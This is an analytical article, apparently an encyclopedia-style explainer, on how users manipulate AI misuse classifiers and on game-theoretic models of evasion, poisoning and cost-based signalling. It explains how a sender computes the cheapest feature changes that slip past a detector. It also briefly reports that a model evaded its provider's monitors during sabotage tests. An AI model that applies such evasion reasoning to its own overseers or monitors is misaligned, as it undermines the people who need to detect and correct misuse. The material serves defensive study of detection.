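# Adversarial manipulation of classifier features in AI misuse detection

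## What a misuse detector sees and what it must infer

Misuse detection is an AI provider's attempt to find users who use its system for harmful purposes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted activity including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Providers do much of this work with classifiers, programs that take measurable properties of a request or an account, known as features, and return a verdict. Users produce many of these features, so a user who knows or guesses what the classifier responds to can change them and continue with the same purpose. Researchers call this adversarial manipulation. The problem predates chatbots, and Vorobeychik's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* traces its study back to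 spam, malware and intrusion detection.

Detecting misuse is hard even without adversarial manipulation. Whether a request counts as misuse often depends on its purpose, which a provider cannot observe. A request to find the exploitable flaw in a piece of server software may come from the engineer who maintains the server or from someone who plans to break into it, and both may use the same words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes detectors built for Google DeepMind's Gemini models, reports that harmful cyber prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, and somewhat resemble the even more common requests for help with code. Context sometimes makes the purpose clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals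 a harmful intent, although the whole conversation can.

### Signals, scores and thresholds

The *sender* is whoever produces the input that a detector judges, here usually a user of an AI system, who may be honest or malicious. A *detector* is any rule or model that turns observed signals into a suspicion score or a decision. A *signal*, or feature, is one measurable property of a request, session, account or network of accounts, such as a question's topic or the number of requests in an hour.

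A *monitor* is a detector that reads an AI system's conversations or actions, either as they happen or afterwards. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three choices: which part of the conversation it sees, at which points it evaluates, and what function produces the score. Scores in the paper run from 1 to 10, and the monitor raises a flag the first time the score reaches a *threshold*. The paper ties the threshold to the capacity for human review, since every flag on an honest user takes up a reviewer's time.

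The *detection rate* is the share of malicious senders that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest senders that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Axelsson (1999) describes the two extremes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. A detector that flags everything has both rates at 100%, and one that flags nothing has both at zero. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves between these extremes gives the detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

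### Measuring how much a signal reveals

A signal's *informativeness* is how well it separates malicious from honest senders. For a single signal, the natural measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of malicious senders who show the signal divided by the share of honest senders who show it. If 30% of malicious accounts and 1% of honest accounts send bursts of requests about one company's login pages, the likelihood ratio of such a burst is 30. The absence of a burst is weak evidence that an account is honest, since 70% of malicious and 99% of honest accounts lack one, a ratio of about 0.7. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the odds that the account was malicious before anyone looked at the signal gives the odds afterwards.

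All this holds only for the population in which the percentages were measured. If malicious users learn about the rule and only 2% of them still send such bursts, the ratio falls from 30 to 2, even though honest users behave as before. A feature's measured informativeness can therefore change a great deal once users respond to the rule.

The usual performance measure for a detector that outputs a score is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two malicious accounts score 8 and 5, and three honest accounts score 6, 3 and 1. The malicious account scores higher in five of the six malicious-honest pairs (all but 5 and 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

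A high AUC can still mislead, because it averages over every threshold, including many that produce too many false positives for any provider to use. A detector that ranks every malicious account above 98% of the honest ones but below the remaining 2% has an AUC of 0.98, yet it flags no malicious accounts at any false-positive rate under 2%.

### Why most flags are wrong

Such low rates matter because malicious users are rare. A provider might have 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 90% of the malicious accounts but also flags 1% of the honest ones.

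| | Malicious accounts | Honest accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, which is under 1%. An analyst who opened flagged accounts at random would read about 112 for each malicious one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by a flag's likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%) gives the same result, odds of 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

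The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of which belong to intrusions. For two thirds of the alarms to be genuine, the detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, even if it catches every intrusion. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of the alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expects that nobody would bother to respond at that point.

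Catching more malicious accounts would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the detector in the table caught all 100 malicious accounts instead of 90, that share would stay just under 1%. If instead its false-positive rate fell to 0.05%, it would flag about 500 honest accounts, and roughly 15% of its flags would be correct.

Some deployed systems report rates of that order. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured a flag rate of 0.05% when they ran Anthropic's newer classifiers silently on real traffic, against 0.38% for the previous generation. But these rates are per exchange (a request and its answer), whereas the table's figures are for accounts. An honest user with 1,000 exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, has a 39% chance of at least one. Real flags are not independent. A toxicologist will trip a chemistry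 filter repeatedly while most people never do, so the figure for a typical user is probably lower. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, ask designers of security classifiers to state their unit of analysis and the expected likelihood of an attack for this reason.

Pramod and colleagues observe that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it, and they report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. That is a reasonable basis for comparing monitors, but a provider that accepted the same rate across the million accounts above would flag up to 99,990 honest ones.

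*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for a population of users, where acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting some time before responding to a signal. AI providers have mostly put detectors in sequence instead, so that a flag from one that uses little compute leads to a closer look.

### Where providers place detectors

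The classifiers closest to the user read requests and answers. OpenAI scans all conversations with Astra in two steps. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety policy decides which category of risk the answer falls into and whether to block it. Cunningham and colleagues also use two steps, and their classifier reads each answer together with the request that produced it, because some answers look harmless on their own. In one version of their system, the first step passed about 10% of traffic to the second. Because the first step only passes flagged exchanges on, it can tolerate many more false positives than a classifier that refuses outright.

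An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes from text as it produces an answer. Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe when its score is very low or very high and send the cases in between, which can be fewer than one in ten, to a full language model. In OpenAI's version, for higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful.

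Other detectors examine more than one exchange. *Magnet* (2026) argues that detectors miss harmful goals spread over several sessions when they assess each session separately. Anthropic summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that human reviewers can see patterns of use. Wider context can also correct false positives. When Anthropic ran a classifier for nuclear topics, reviewing several flagged conversations together correctly identified some of them as harmless discussion of current events.

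Repeated or serious flags accumulate on an account. An OpenAI account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban, and the company may invite the user to apply for *verified access*, which limits some capabilities to users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked. Many people use a model through another company's product, so OpenAI lets its business customers attach an identifier for each end user. Without these identifiers, one person's abuse could lead to enforcement against everyone who uses that product.

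Human investigators are the last to examine a case and have the most information about it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that takes leads from the company's detection tools and from outside partners, works out what an actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was, and uses the findings to improve the classifiers. This work takes time, so it may finish too late to prevent harm. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data, which nobody can recall once it has left. A classifier that screens requests can act before any harm happens, but it has little information about the person making them.

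### Who controls the signals

For manipulation, a detector's position matters less than who determines the values it reads. AI agents browse the web and operate other software, so conversations with them contain text from several parties. Pramod and colleagues label each message in their benchmark with its source. Signals outside the conversation can also be sorted by source.

| Who determines the signal | Examples | What a malicious sender can do about it |
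|---|---|---|
| The sender | Wording, stated purpose, timing of requests, uploaded files, details given at sign-up | Change it directly |
| The AI system | Answers, use of tools, internal activations | Influence it through what the sender asks |
| The provider | Creation date of the account, request logs, earlier flags, outcome of an identity check | Change the behaviour that the provider records, or use another account |
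| Third parties | Payment records, end-user identifiers from business customers, tips from partners, posts on forums | Deceive or compromise the third party, or avoid its notice |

The rows overlap. A provider's log can be accurate about an account but wrong about the person using it, as in cases Anthropic reports where attackers used stolen API keys (the credentials that give software access to a model). A third party can also be the attacker. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, the page's author wrote the harmful text, and a detector that blames the account holder flags an honest user.

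Signals from the AI system are attractive to monitor because a malicious user can reword a request freely but still needs the system to do the thing requested. In Pramod and colleagues' setting, only the agent can carry out the harmful act, so they monitor what the agent does. How much this restricts the user depends on how hard those signals are to fake.

Cárdenas and Baras grade attackers by how much they control. The weakest cannot alter the features and chooses only how often to attack, so the base rate in the table above is already partly the attacker's decision. A stronger one can modify the features within limits. The strongest chooses the whole pattern of attack behaviour. They argue that a defender facing this attacker cannot trust a machine-learning estimate of what attacks look like, because the attacker may behave differently after training ends. In terms of the likelihood ratio,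 the provider can still learn the denominator from honest users, but the attacker controls the numerator.

### Evasion, poisoning and models that misbehave

*Manipulation* means changing a signal to alter the detector's verdict without changing the underlying purpose. *Evasion* is manipulation that succeeds in getting a malicious sender classified as honest. In Vorobeychik's general form of the problem, a sender with features x faces a detector f with fixed settings θ. The sender looks for a change δ that makes f(x + δ; θ) give the verdict the sender wants, subject to c(δ) ≤ ε, where c(δ) is the *manipulation cost* (money, time, skill, added risk or lost usefulness) and ε is the highest cost the sender will accept. Some changes are impossible at any cost. For example, a malware writer may be unable to remove the features that make the malware work. Vorobeychik also acknowledges that the commonly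 used cost functions are highly stylised and chosen more for convenience than for realism.

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker tampers with the detector's training data so that training produces different settings θ, for example by getting mislabelled conversations into the data for a provider's next classifier. Successful poisoning changes the detector itself, so it can affect verdicts on everyone, whereas evasion changes only the verdicts on particular inputs.

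An AI system can also do harm that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways, and the company monitors each separately. The misuse monitor looks for prohibited help, while the misalignment monitor reads the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions. Research on unauthorised actions, known as AI control, assumes that the agent is the only source of harm. The model's reasoning and actions are then evidence produced by the suspect, whereas in a misuse case they come from a party with no stake in hiding the user's purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks when testers pushed it to do so.

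## How a sender responds to a known detector

A sender who knows how a detector works can calculate which signals to change and whether the change is worth its cost. Vorobeychik's formula sets a fixed limit on that cost. Game-theoretic models derive the limit from what the sender stands to gain, and also cover how the detector's owner should respond. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents an early model of this kind for spam filters. Unlike earlier methods for learning from changing data, it allows the change to depend on the classifier.

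### The cheapest disguise

The model has two players, the filter's owner and the adversary, and each assigns a utility (a number for how good or bad it is) to every outcome. The owner gains utility from correct verdicts, loses it from wrong ones and may also lose some by measuring a feature. In the spam experiments, the owner's utility was 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for letting a spam message through, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. The adversary gained 20 whenever a spam message passed as legitimate. The adversary weighs that gain against W(x, x′), the utility it loses by turning message x into message x′, which is the sum of the losses from changing each feature. Only the adversary changes anything, and legitimate messages arrive as written.

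The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It takes the logarithm of each feature's likelihood ratio, adds these up together with the log of the prior odds, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer whose message is over the threshold looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. Suppose the gap is 3, and three changes are possible:

| Change | Lowers the total by | Cost |
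|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 |

No single change is enough. Changes A and B together cost 6, A and C cost 7, and B and C cost 5 and close the gap exactly. The spammer therefore makes changes B and C if getting past the filter is worth more than 5, and otherwise leaves the message alone. With many features, finding the lowest-cost set of changes becomes a hard combinatorial problem, but Dalvi and colleagues found a method that took about half a second per message in their slowest test.

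The owner responds with the same calculation. For each kind of spam, the owner works out which disguise the spammer would choose, then recalculates how common each kind of message is among spam. Suppose 2% of legitimate messages and 0.1% of spam messages have a certain form, a likelihood ratio of 0.05. If spammers would also choose that form to disguise another 10% of spam, its share of spam rises to 10.1% and its likelihood ratio to about 5, so the form changes from good evidence that a message is legitimate to evidence that it is spam.

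A message form becomes less suspicious when spammers abandon it. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that manipulation could therefore reduce false positives, because spammers would hardly ever send undisguised spam, and the filter could deliver legitimate messages that happened to look like it. This reasoning holds only if every spammer adapts, since a spammer who had never heard of the filter would send the undisguised message and get it delivered.

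The tests used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody manipulated them. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a new filter designed to counter this manipulation missed 93. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164. The adversary was a program that followed the strategy the new filter was designed to counter, so the results show how much a defender gains by predicting the sender's strategy correctly, but not how often a defender would predict it correctly.

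When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding test, they never reached a stable outcome. Spammers added words that the filter associated with legitimate mail, those words became common in spam, and the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped the words, which made the words look legitimate again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

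### Publishing the rule first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, have the defender anticipate the reply before choosing a rule at all. The defender publishes a rule f, and a sender with features x then picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the value of the verdict and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. The solution is the sender's *best response*, the change of signals that serves the sender best, given the detector and the costs. In the paper a favourable verdict counts as +1 and an unfavourable one as −1, so turning one into the other is worth 2, and a sender does it only if the cheapest way costs less than 2. The defender knows the costs and chooses the rule that gives the most correct verdicts after everyone has responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other observes the move.

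Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with unread books, whether their child is a weak student or a strong one. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam model, only malicious senders manipulate their features. The main difference in Hardt and colleagues' model is that anyone who would otherwise get an unfavourable verdict can do so, including someone who deserves a favourable one. Their model also scores a classifier by how many of its verdicts are correct, whereas Dalvi and colleagues can treat a false positive as a thousand times worse than a miss. *PAC-learning for Strategic Classification* allows senders to have any preferences, and treats purely adversarial senders, who all want the opposite of their true label, as a special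 case.

Misuse detection falls between the two games. A security engineer whose legitimate requests keep getting blocked has the same reason to reword them as an intruder. But many honest users will never learn that a detector exists, so they will make no effort to satisfy it.

### Moving a cut-off

Suppose a provider gives every account a suspicion score and flags those that score 50 or more. Before any manipulation, all accounts at 50 or above are malicious and all accounts below 50 are honest. Avoiding a flag is worth $10 to a sender, and lowering the score costs $2 per point. A sender therefore gains from manipulation only if a reduction of less than 5 points is enough to avoid a flag. Malicious senders with true scores from 50 to just under 55 lower their scores below 50 and escape, while those at 55 or above would spend at least as much as they gained.

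The provider can reply by lowering the cut-off by those 5 points, to 45.

| True score | Cut-off at 50 | Cut-off at 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 (honest) | No flag | No flag |
| 45 to just under 50 (honest) | No flag | Flag, unless the user pays up to 10 to get below 45 |
| 50 to just under 55 (malicious) | Sender pays up to 10 and escapes | Flag, since escape costs more than 10 |
| 55 or more (malicious) | Flag | Flag |

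If honest users respond as readily as malicious ones, the lower cut-off classifies everyone correctly, but some honest users have to change what they send to get a verdict they deserved anyway. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives the reverse case, in which people want a high score, the true boundary is 50, and publishing a cut-off of 52 restores perfect accuracy. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, the most accurate published rule also puts the greatest burden on deserving people.

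If honest users do not adapt, lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false positives. Suppose that, among the million accounts in the earlier base-rate example, 20 of the 100 malicious ones score between 50 and 55 and 1% of the honest ones score between 45 and 50. Lowering the cut-off then catches 20 more malicious accounts and flags 9,999 more honest ones.

The size of the shift is the value of the verdict divided by the cost per point, so a signal that costs twice as much to change needs half the shift. Hardt and colleagues prove a more general result for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, a function g assigns each state a number, and moving from x to x′ costs g(x′) − g(x), or nothing if g(x′) is lower. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Since a sender can move for free between two states with the same g, a rule gains nothing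 by treating them differently, and the best rule is a cut-off on g. An efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples.

Without a restriction of this kind on costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes the global optimum as computationally intractable, and considers rules that are only locally optimal. A provider with many signals and complicated costs should therefore not expect to compute the best rule.

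### When neither side can commit

The cut-off of 45 works only if the provider keeps it, even when its own records make a higher cut-off look better. Suppose honest users do not respond to the cut-off. Malicious accounts stay at their true scores of 50 or more because getting below 45 is not worth it to them, so every account flagged between 45 and 50 belongs to an honest user. An analyst would conclude from these records that a cut-off of 50 separates the two groups perfectly. But once the provider raises the cut-off to 50, malicious senders with true scores between 50 and 55 lower their scores to get below it, and a lower cut-off looks better again. *Commitment* means choosing a rule in advance and keeping it even when the resulting data make a different rule look better.

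If neither side commits to a strategy in advance, the two might reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing its own strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists when each change is either impossible for the adversary or carries a penalty of one unit, and they left the general case open. They doubted that equilibria were much use here, because the theory assumes an opponent who plays optimally.

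*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) solves a version of the game in which both sides choose at the same time. The defender faces an attacker with probability p, and otherwise an honest user whose behaviour follows a fixed probability distribution. The attacker gains a reward R(v) from an attack v and loses c_d if detected. The defender's loss is the attacker's net gain plus a penalty of c_fa for each honest user flagged.

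In most cases no equilibrium exists in which both sides play predictably. The attacker would stay just below any fixed threshold, and the defender would flag any behaviour the attacker always repeated, so the attacker would switch to another. Each side therefore randomises, with probabilities that leave the other unable to do better by changing its strategy.

In their numerical example, a user can access a target up to 100 times, and honest users do so 20 times on average. One user in five is an attacker. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. In equilibrium, the defender picks each threshold from 24 to 100 accesses with probability 1/120 and flags nobody in the remaining 36% of cases. A user with i accesses, where i is at least 23, therefore has an (i − 23)/120 chance of being flagged. An attacker who stops at 23 gains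 23 with no risk. An attacker who goes to 100 has a 77/120 chance of losing 120, an expected loss of 77, and so also gains 23 on average. Every number in between gives the same average, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them.

The attacker's probabilities in turn make the defender indifferent between flagging and not flagging. If α is the probability that an attacker makes i accesses and P is the probability that an honest user does, flagging users with i accesses gives the defender an expected gain of 0.2 × α × 120 and an expected loss of 0.8 × P × 140. These are equal when α is about 4.7 times P. The attacker therefore copies the behaviour of honest users, but only from 23 accesses upwards, where the rewards are highest.

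In this equilibrium, almost all of the detector's benefit comes from deterring attacks. Attackers make between 25 and 26 accesses on average, whereas without the detector every attacker would make 100. The defender flags only about 2% of attackers, along with roughly 0.45% of honest users, so the detector would seem useless if judged by its detection rate.

The result assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when detected, as Dritsoula and colleagues discuss. That fits a malicious app that earns money before a store removes it, and would fit an AI provider that reviews conversations afterwards and bans accounts. It does not fit a spam filter, or a classifier that blocks an answer before the user sees it. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, call the assumption unreasonable for bank fraud. They allow any payoffs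 for detected and undetected attacks, and let the defender be unsure what the attacker wants. In their model too, equilibria exist only when both sides randomise.

Roussillon and Loiseau also compare equilibrium play with moving first. In their game, the defender's equilibrium strategy gives the best guaranteed result against any attacker, and so does an optimal strategy for a defender who moves first. The defender therefore loses nothing if attackers learn the probability of each threshold, provided they cannot see which one the defender has drawn. This is because the attacker and the defender have opposed interests in everything except false alarms, which the attacker cannot influence. In Hardt and colleagues' game, commitment can make a real difference because a good student and a good school both want the student admitted, and the school's rule is fixed and public.

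The more realistic order of play depends on what the sender can find out. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) has the defender move first because a spam filter is already running when the spammer starts rewriting messages. Roussillon and Loiseau prefer simultaneous play when the attacker cannot know the defender's strategy perfectly. An AI provider's classifiers are in place before the user types anything, but the provider does not publish their settings. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that most of the literature assumes the sender knows the rule exactly.

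### Senders who miscalculate

The defender also needs to know the sender's costs, and *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) notes that most work in the field assumes this knowledge. An error in either direction leads to misclassified senders. Suppose the provider sets its cut-off at 45 because it believes avoiding a flag is worth 10 to senders. If it is really worth 16, senders will move by up to 8 points, and malicious senders with scores from 50 to just under 53 will escape. If it is really worth 6, senders will move by less than 3 points, and honest users between 48 and 50 will stay flagged because getting below 45 is not worth it to them.

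Rough estimates of a sender's costs may still be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function based on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute. They assumed this function was only roughly right and varied the amount of manipulation. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the cost function had significant errors and there was only a little manipulation.

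A sender may also have several equally good replies. Hardt and colleagues assume that a sender who is indifferent between moving and staying will stay. Benfield and colleagues instead prepare for whichever of the sender's best replies hurts the defender most, and do not assume that the sender prefers the smallest change. In their experiments on spam emails and fake reviews, their model predicted future data better than an earlier model that did make that assumption. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) proves that arbitrary tie-breaking can multiply the number of mistakes made by detectors that learn as they go. The paper also lists work on senders who respond with random errors, improve in small steps or plan several rounds ahead.

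People also make systematic mistakes about what a detector responds to. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a user study in which participants saw explanations of a model but still misjudged how much each feature mattered. They responded to the model less effectively than they could have, especially when it had many features or weighted them very unequally. A sender who makes the same mistake may spend effort on a signal that hardly affects the verdict, even when they can see the detector's rule.

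*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people decide under risk. Its simulated senders judge their prospects against a rough reference point, distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. With the paper's default settings, a 5% chance of success counts as about 11%, an 80% chance counts as about 68%, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. In the cut-off example, that last factor alone makes each point of change feel like a loss of 4.5, so a sender will move by only about 2.2 points. A cut-off of about 47.8 would therefore be low enough, and a provider that chose 45 would be flagging honest users to stop manipulation that nobody would attempt. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. Under-defence is the opposite, where senders change more than a rational sender would. For example,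 a malicious sender with a score of 52 who gives up 16 to avoid a flag worth 10 loses more than they gain, but still gets below 45.

Lv and colleagues trained a classifier to expect rational senders. Against biased senders, its accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points on each of their six datasets, including a drop from 83.9% to 78.4% on the spam data. A classifier that expected biased senders scored 89.3% against them and 82.9% against rational ones. These results probably overstate the new method's accuracy, because Lv and colleagues simulated the biased senders with the same psychological theory that they built into the classifier. But they do show that assuming a perfectly rational sender is not necessarily the cautious choice, since it can cause both misses and false positives.

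People also find it difficult to randomise. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reviews experiments in which rock-paper-scissors players tended to repeat a move after winning and switch after losing, producing cycles that an opponent could predict. Real attackers are therefore unlikely to copy honest behaviour in exactly the proportions that Dritsoula and colleagues calculate. The guarantee of the defender's equilibrium strategy holds whatever the attacker does, but a defender who spotted the attacker's pattern could do better.

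None of these studies observed people misusing an AI system. An organised group with many accounts has more chances to correct its mistakes than a participant in an experiment or a person with a single account, so the best-response assumption may describe the group better than either individual.

### Manipulation or a real change

A sender who responds to a detector is manipulating it only if their underlying purpose stays the same. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* gives the examples of a borrower who opens new credit cards to raise a credit score and a job candidate who memorises answers to common interview questions. Both improve the signal without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. A user who gives up a planned break-in and starts securing their own server has changed their purpose, even if their requests now look just like those of an intruder posing as an engineer.

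Hardt and colleagues judge every verdict against the features the sender had at the start, so their model does not account for a sender who reforms. That is reasonable for a single application or email. But an AI account may stay open for years, and a provider that reasoned this way would keep treating a reformed user as malicious.

The distinction can blur when a sender has to give something up to avoid detection. Hardt and colleagues describe a spammer who gets a message past the filter by removing its link to malware, which defeats the message's purpose. A harder case is a user who keeps the same purpose but asks for less. Suppose someone planning a break-in learns that requests for a working attack get flagged, and from then on asks only for general explanations of how the underlying flaws arise. This is manipulation because the purpose hasn't changed, and it is evasion if the user isn't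 flagged. But the user now gets only what the provider would give any student, and has to find the remaining skill elsewhere. This is a success for a classifier that screens single requests, since the user has stopped asking for the dangerous part, but a miss for a detector meant to find malicious accounts. From these questions alone, the provider could catch the user only by also flagging the students who ask them.

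## What makes a signal costly to fake

The cut-off examples took the cost of changing a signal as given, but whether a signal stays useful once senders know about it depends on where that cost comes from and who bears it. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly in job markets, because an employer cannot observe an applicant's ability, just as a provider cannot observe a user's purpose.

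### Statements that cost nothing

Any user can tell a chatbot, at no cost, that they test networks for a living, whether or not it is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cheap talk fails when every type of sender wants the same response, because they all make whichever statement gets it and the receiver learns nothing. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which every type sends the same signal. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver can tell them apart. Honest and malicious users both want the model's help, so if a provider gave more help to self-described testers, intruders would describe themselves as testers too.

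Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender then reports only a range containing the truth, and that under certain assumptions communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. Suppose a user needs some level of technical detail, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The provider wants to give exactly that level, but users always want 0.1 more. Users asked for an exact figure would exaggerate, but they would choose truthfully between two vague statements, "basic" for needs below 0.3 and "advanced" for needs above it. The provider answers with the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user who needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both answers, so everyone below 0.3 prefers to say "basic" and everyone above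 prefers "advanced". If users wanted 0.25 more than they needed, no such dividing line would exist.

At the other extreme, where one side's gain is the other's loss, neither side does better in any equilibrium than if the talk were meaningless, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024). A stated purpose can therefore help a provider choose a suitable answer for an honest user while revealing almost nothing about whether the user is honest.

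Some statements are verifiable, meaning that only a sender for whom they are true can make them. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she has at least a certain level of skill by playing, but she cannot prove that she has no more than that, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a user can prove that a hospital employs them, but not that they have no harmful purpose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers statements between the free and the verifiable, which a sender can fake, but only at a cost.

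### When a cost separates honest from malicious senders

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that education can signal an applicant's productivity to employers only if it costs productive applicants less than unproductive ones. Otherwise, everyone facing the same wages would acquire the same amount of education.

In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A level of education y costs the first group y and the second y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not get that much education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive workers will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education does not make anyone more productive in this example.

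The general requirement is the single-crossing condition. For misuse detection, it means that whenever a stronger signal is worth its extra cost to a malicious sender, it is worth even more to an honest one. Let U(t, s, a) be the payoff to a sender of type t who sends signal s and receives response a, with M for malicious and H for honest. For any stronger signal s′ > s and any responses a and a′, the condition is:

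if U(M, s′, a′) ≥ U(M, s, a), then U(H, s′, a′) > U(H, s, a).

The single-crossing condition gets its name from a graph of signals against responses. A curve through all the combinations that a malicious sender likes equally well crosses any such curve for an honest sender at most once.

Suppose the response is simply access, worth V to a sender, and each unit of the signal costs k. A requirement of y units then separates the two types if

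V_M / k_M < y ≤ V_H / k_H.

For example, a provider might ask users who want help with security testing to document the system they are testing. Each page might take the engineer who runs the system one unit of effort and an intruder four, because the intruder has to invent the details.

| | Access worth 10 to both | Access worth 10 to the engineer, 60 to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Most pages the engineer would write | 10 | 10 |
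| Most pages the intruder would write | 2.5 | 15 |
| Requirement that separates them | Above 2.5 and up to 10 | None |

In the last column, each page still costs the intruder four times as much as it costs the engineer, but any requirement long enough to deter the intruder would deter the engineer first. Spence could compare costs alone because both groups in his example valued the higher wage equally. A provider cannot assume equal value, because a successful attack may be worth far more than a day's legitimate work.

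Separating honest senders from malicious ones also burdens the honest ones, and that burden does not shrink when malicious senders are rare. Sobel points out that the usual separating equilibrium depends on which types exist, not on how common they are. In Spence's example, productive workers keep at most 1.5 after the cost of their education. If only one worker in 10,000 were unproductive, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 1.9999, so nearly all workers would be better off without the signal. A provider that demands documents from everyone therefore needs to show that each malicious user it stops would have done a lot of harm. The burden on honest users is much lighter when they already have the signal, such as a job or an old account, for other reasons.

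### What a faker pays

Manipulation cost includes more than money. In *Data Regulation in Credit Markets*, Rajan and Xiong (2024) consider borrowers who disguise their online profile to get a loan. Switching devices is easy, but faking a record of utility payments is harder because the borrower has to change their habits. Risk counts as an expected loss, so a 2% chance of losing 5,000 costs a sender 100 on average each time. The cost of a less useful attack is harder to estimate because it depends on what the attack was for.

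The sender incurs some of these costs once and others with every account or attempt. Suppose signal A costs 2,000 to learn to fake and then 2 per account, while signal B costs 50 per account and nothing up front.

| Number of accounts | Cost per account, signal A | Cost per account, signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,002 | 50 |
| 10 | 202 | 50 |
| 100 | 22 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 50 |

If evasion is worth 30 per account, signal A deters someone with ten accounts but not an operation with a hundred, while signal B deters both. A provider that considered only the cost of the first fake would choose A, and would stop individuals but not large operations.

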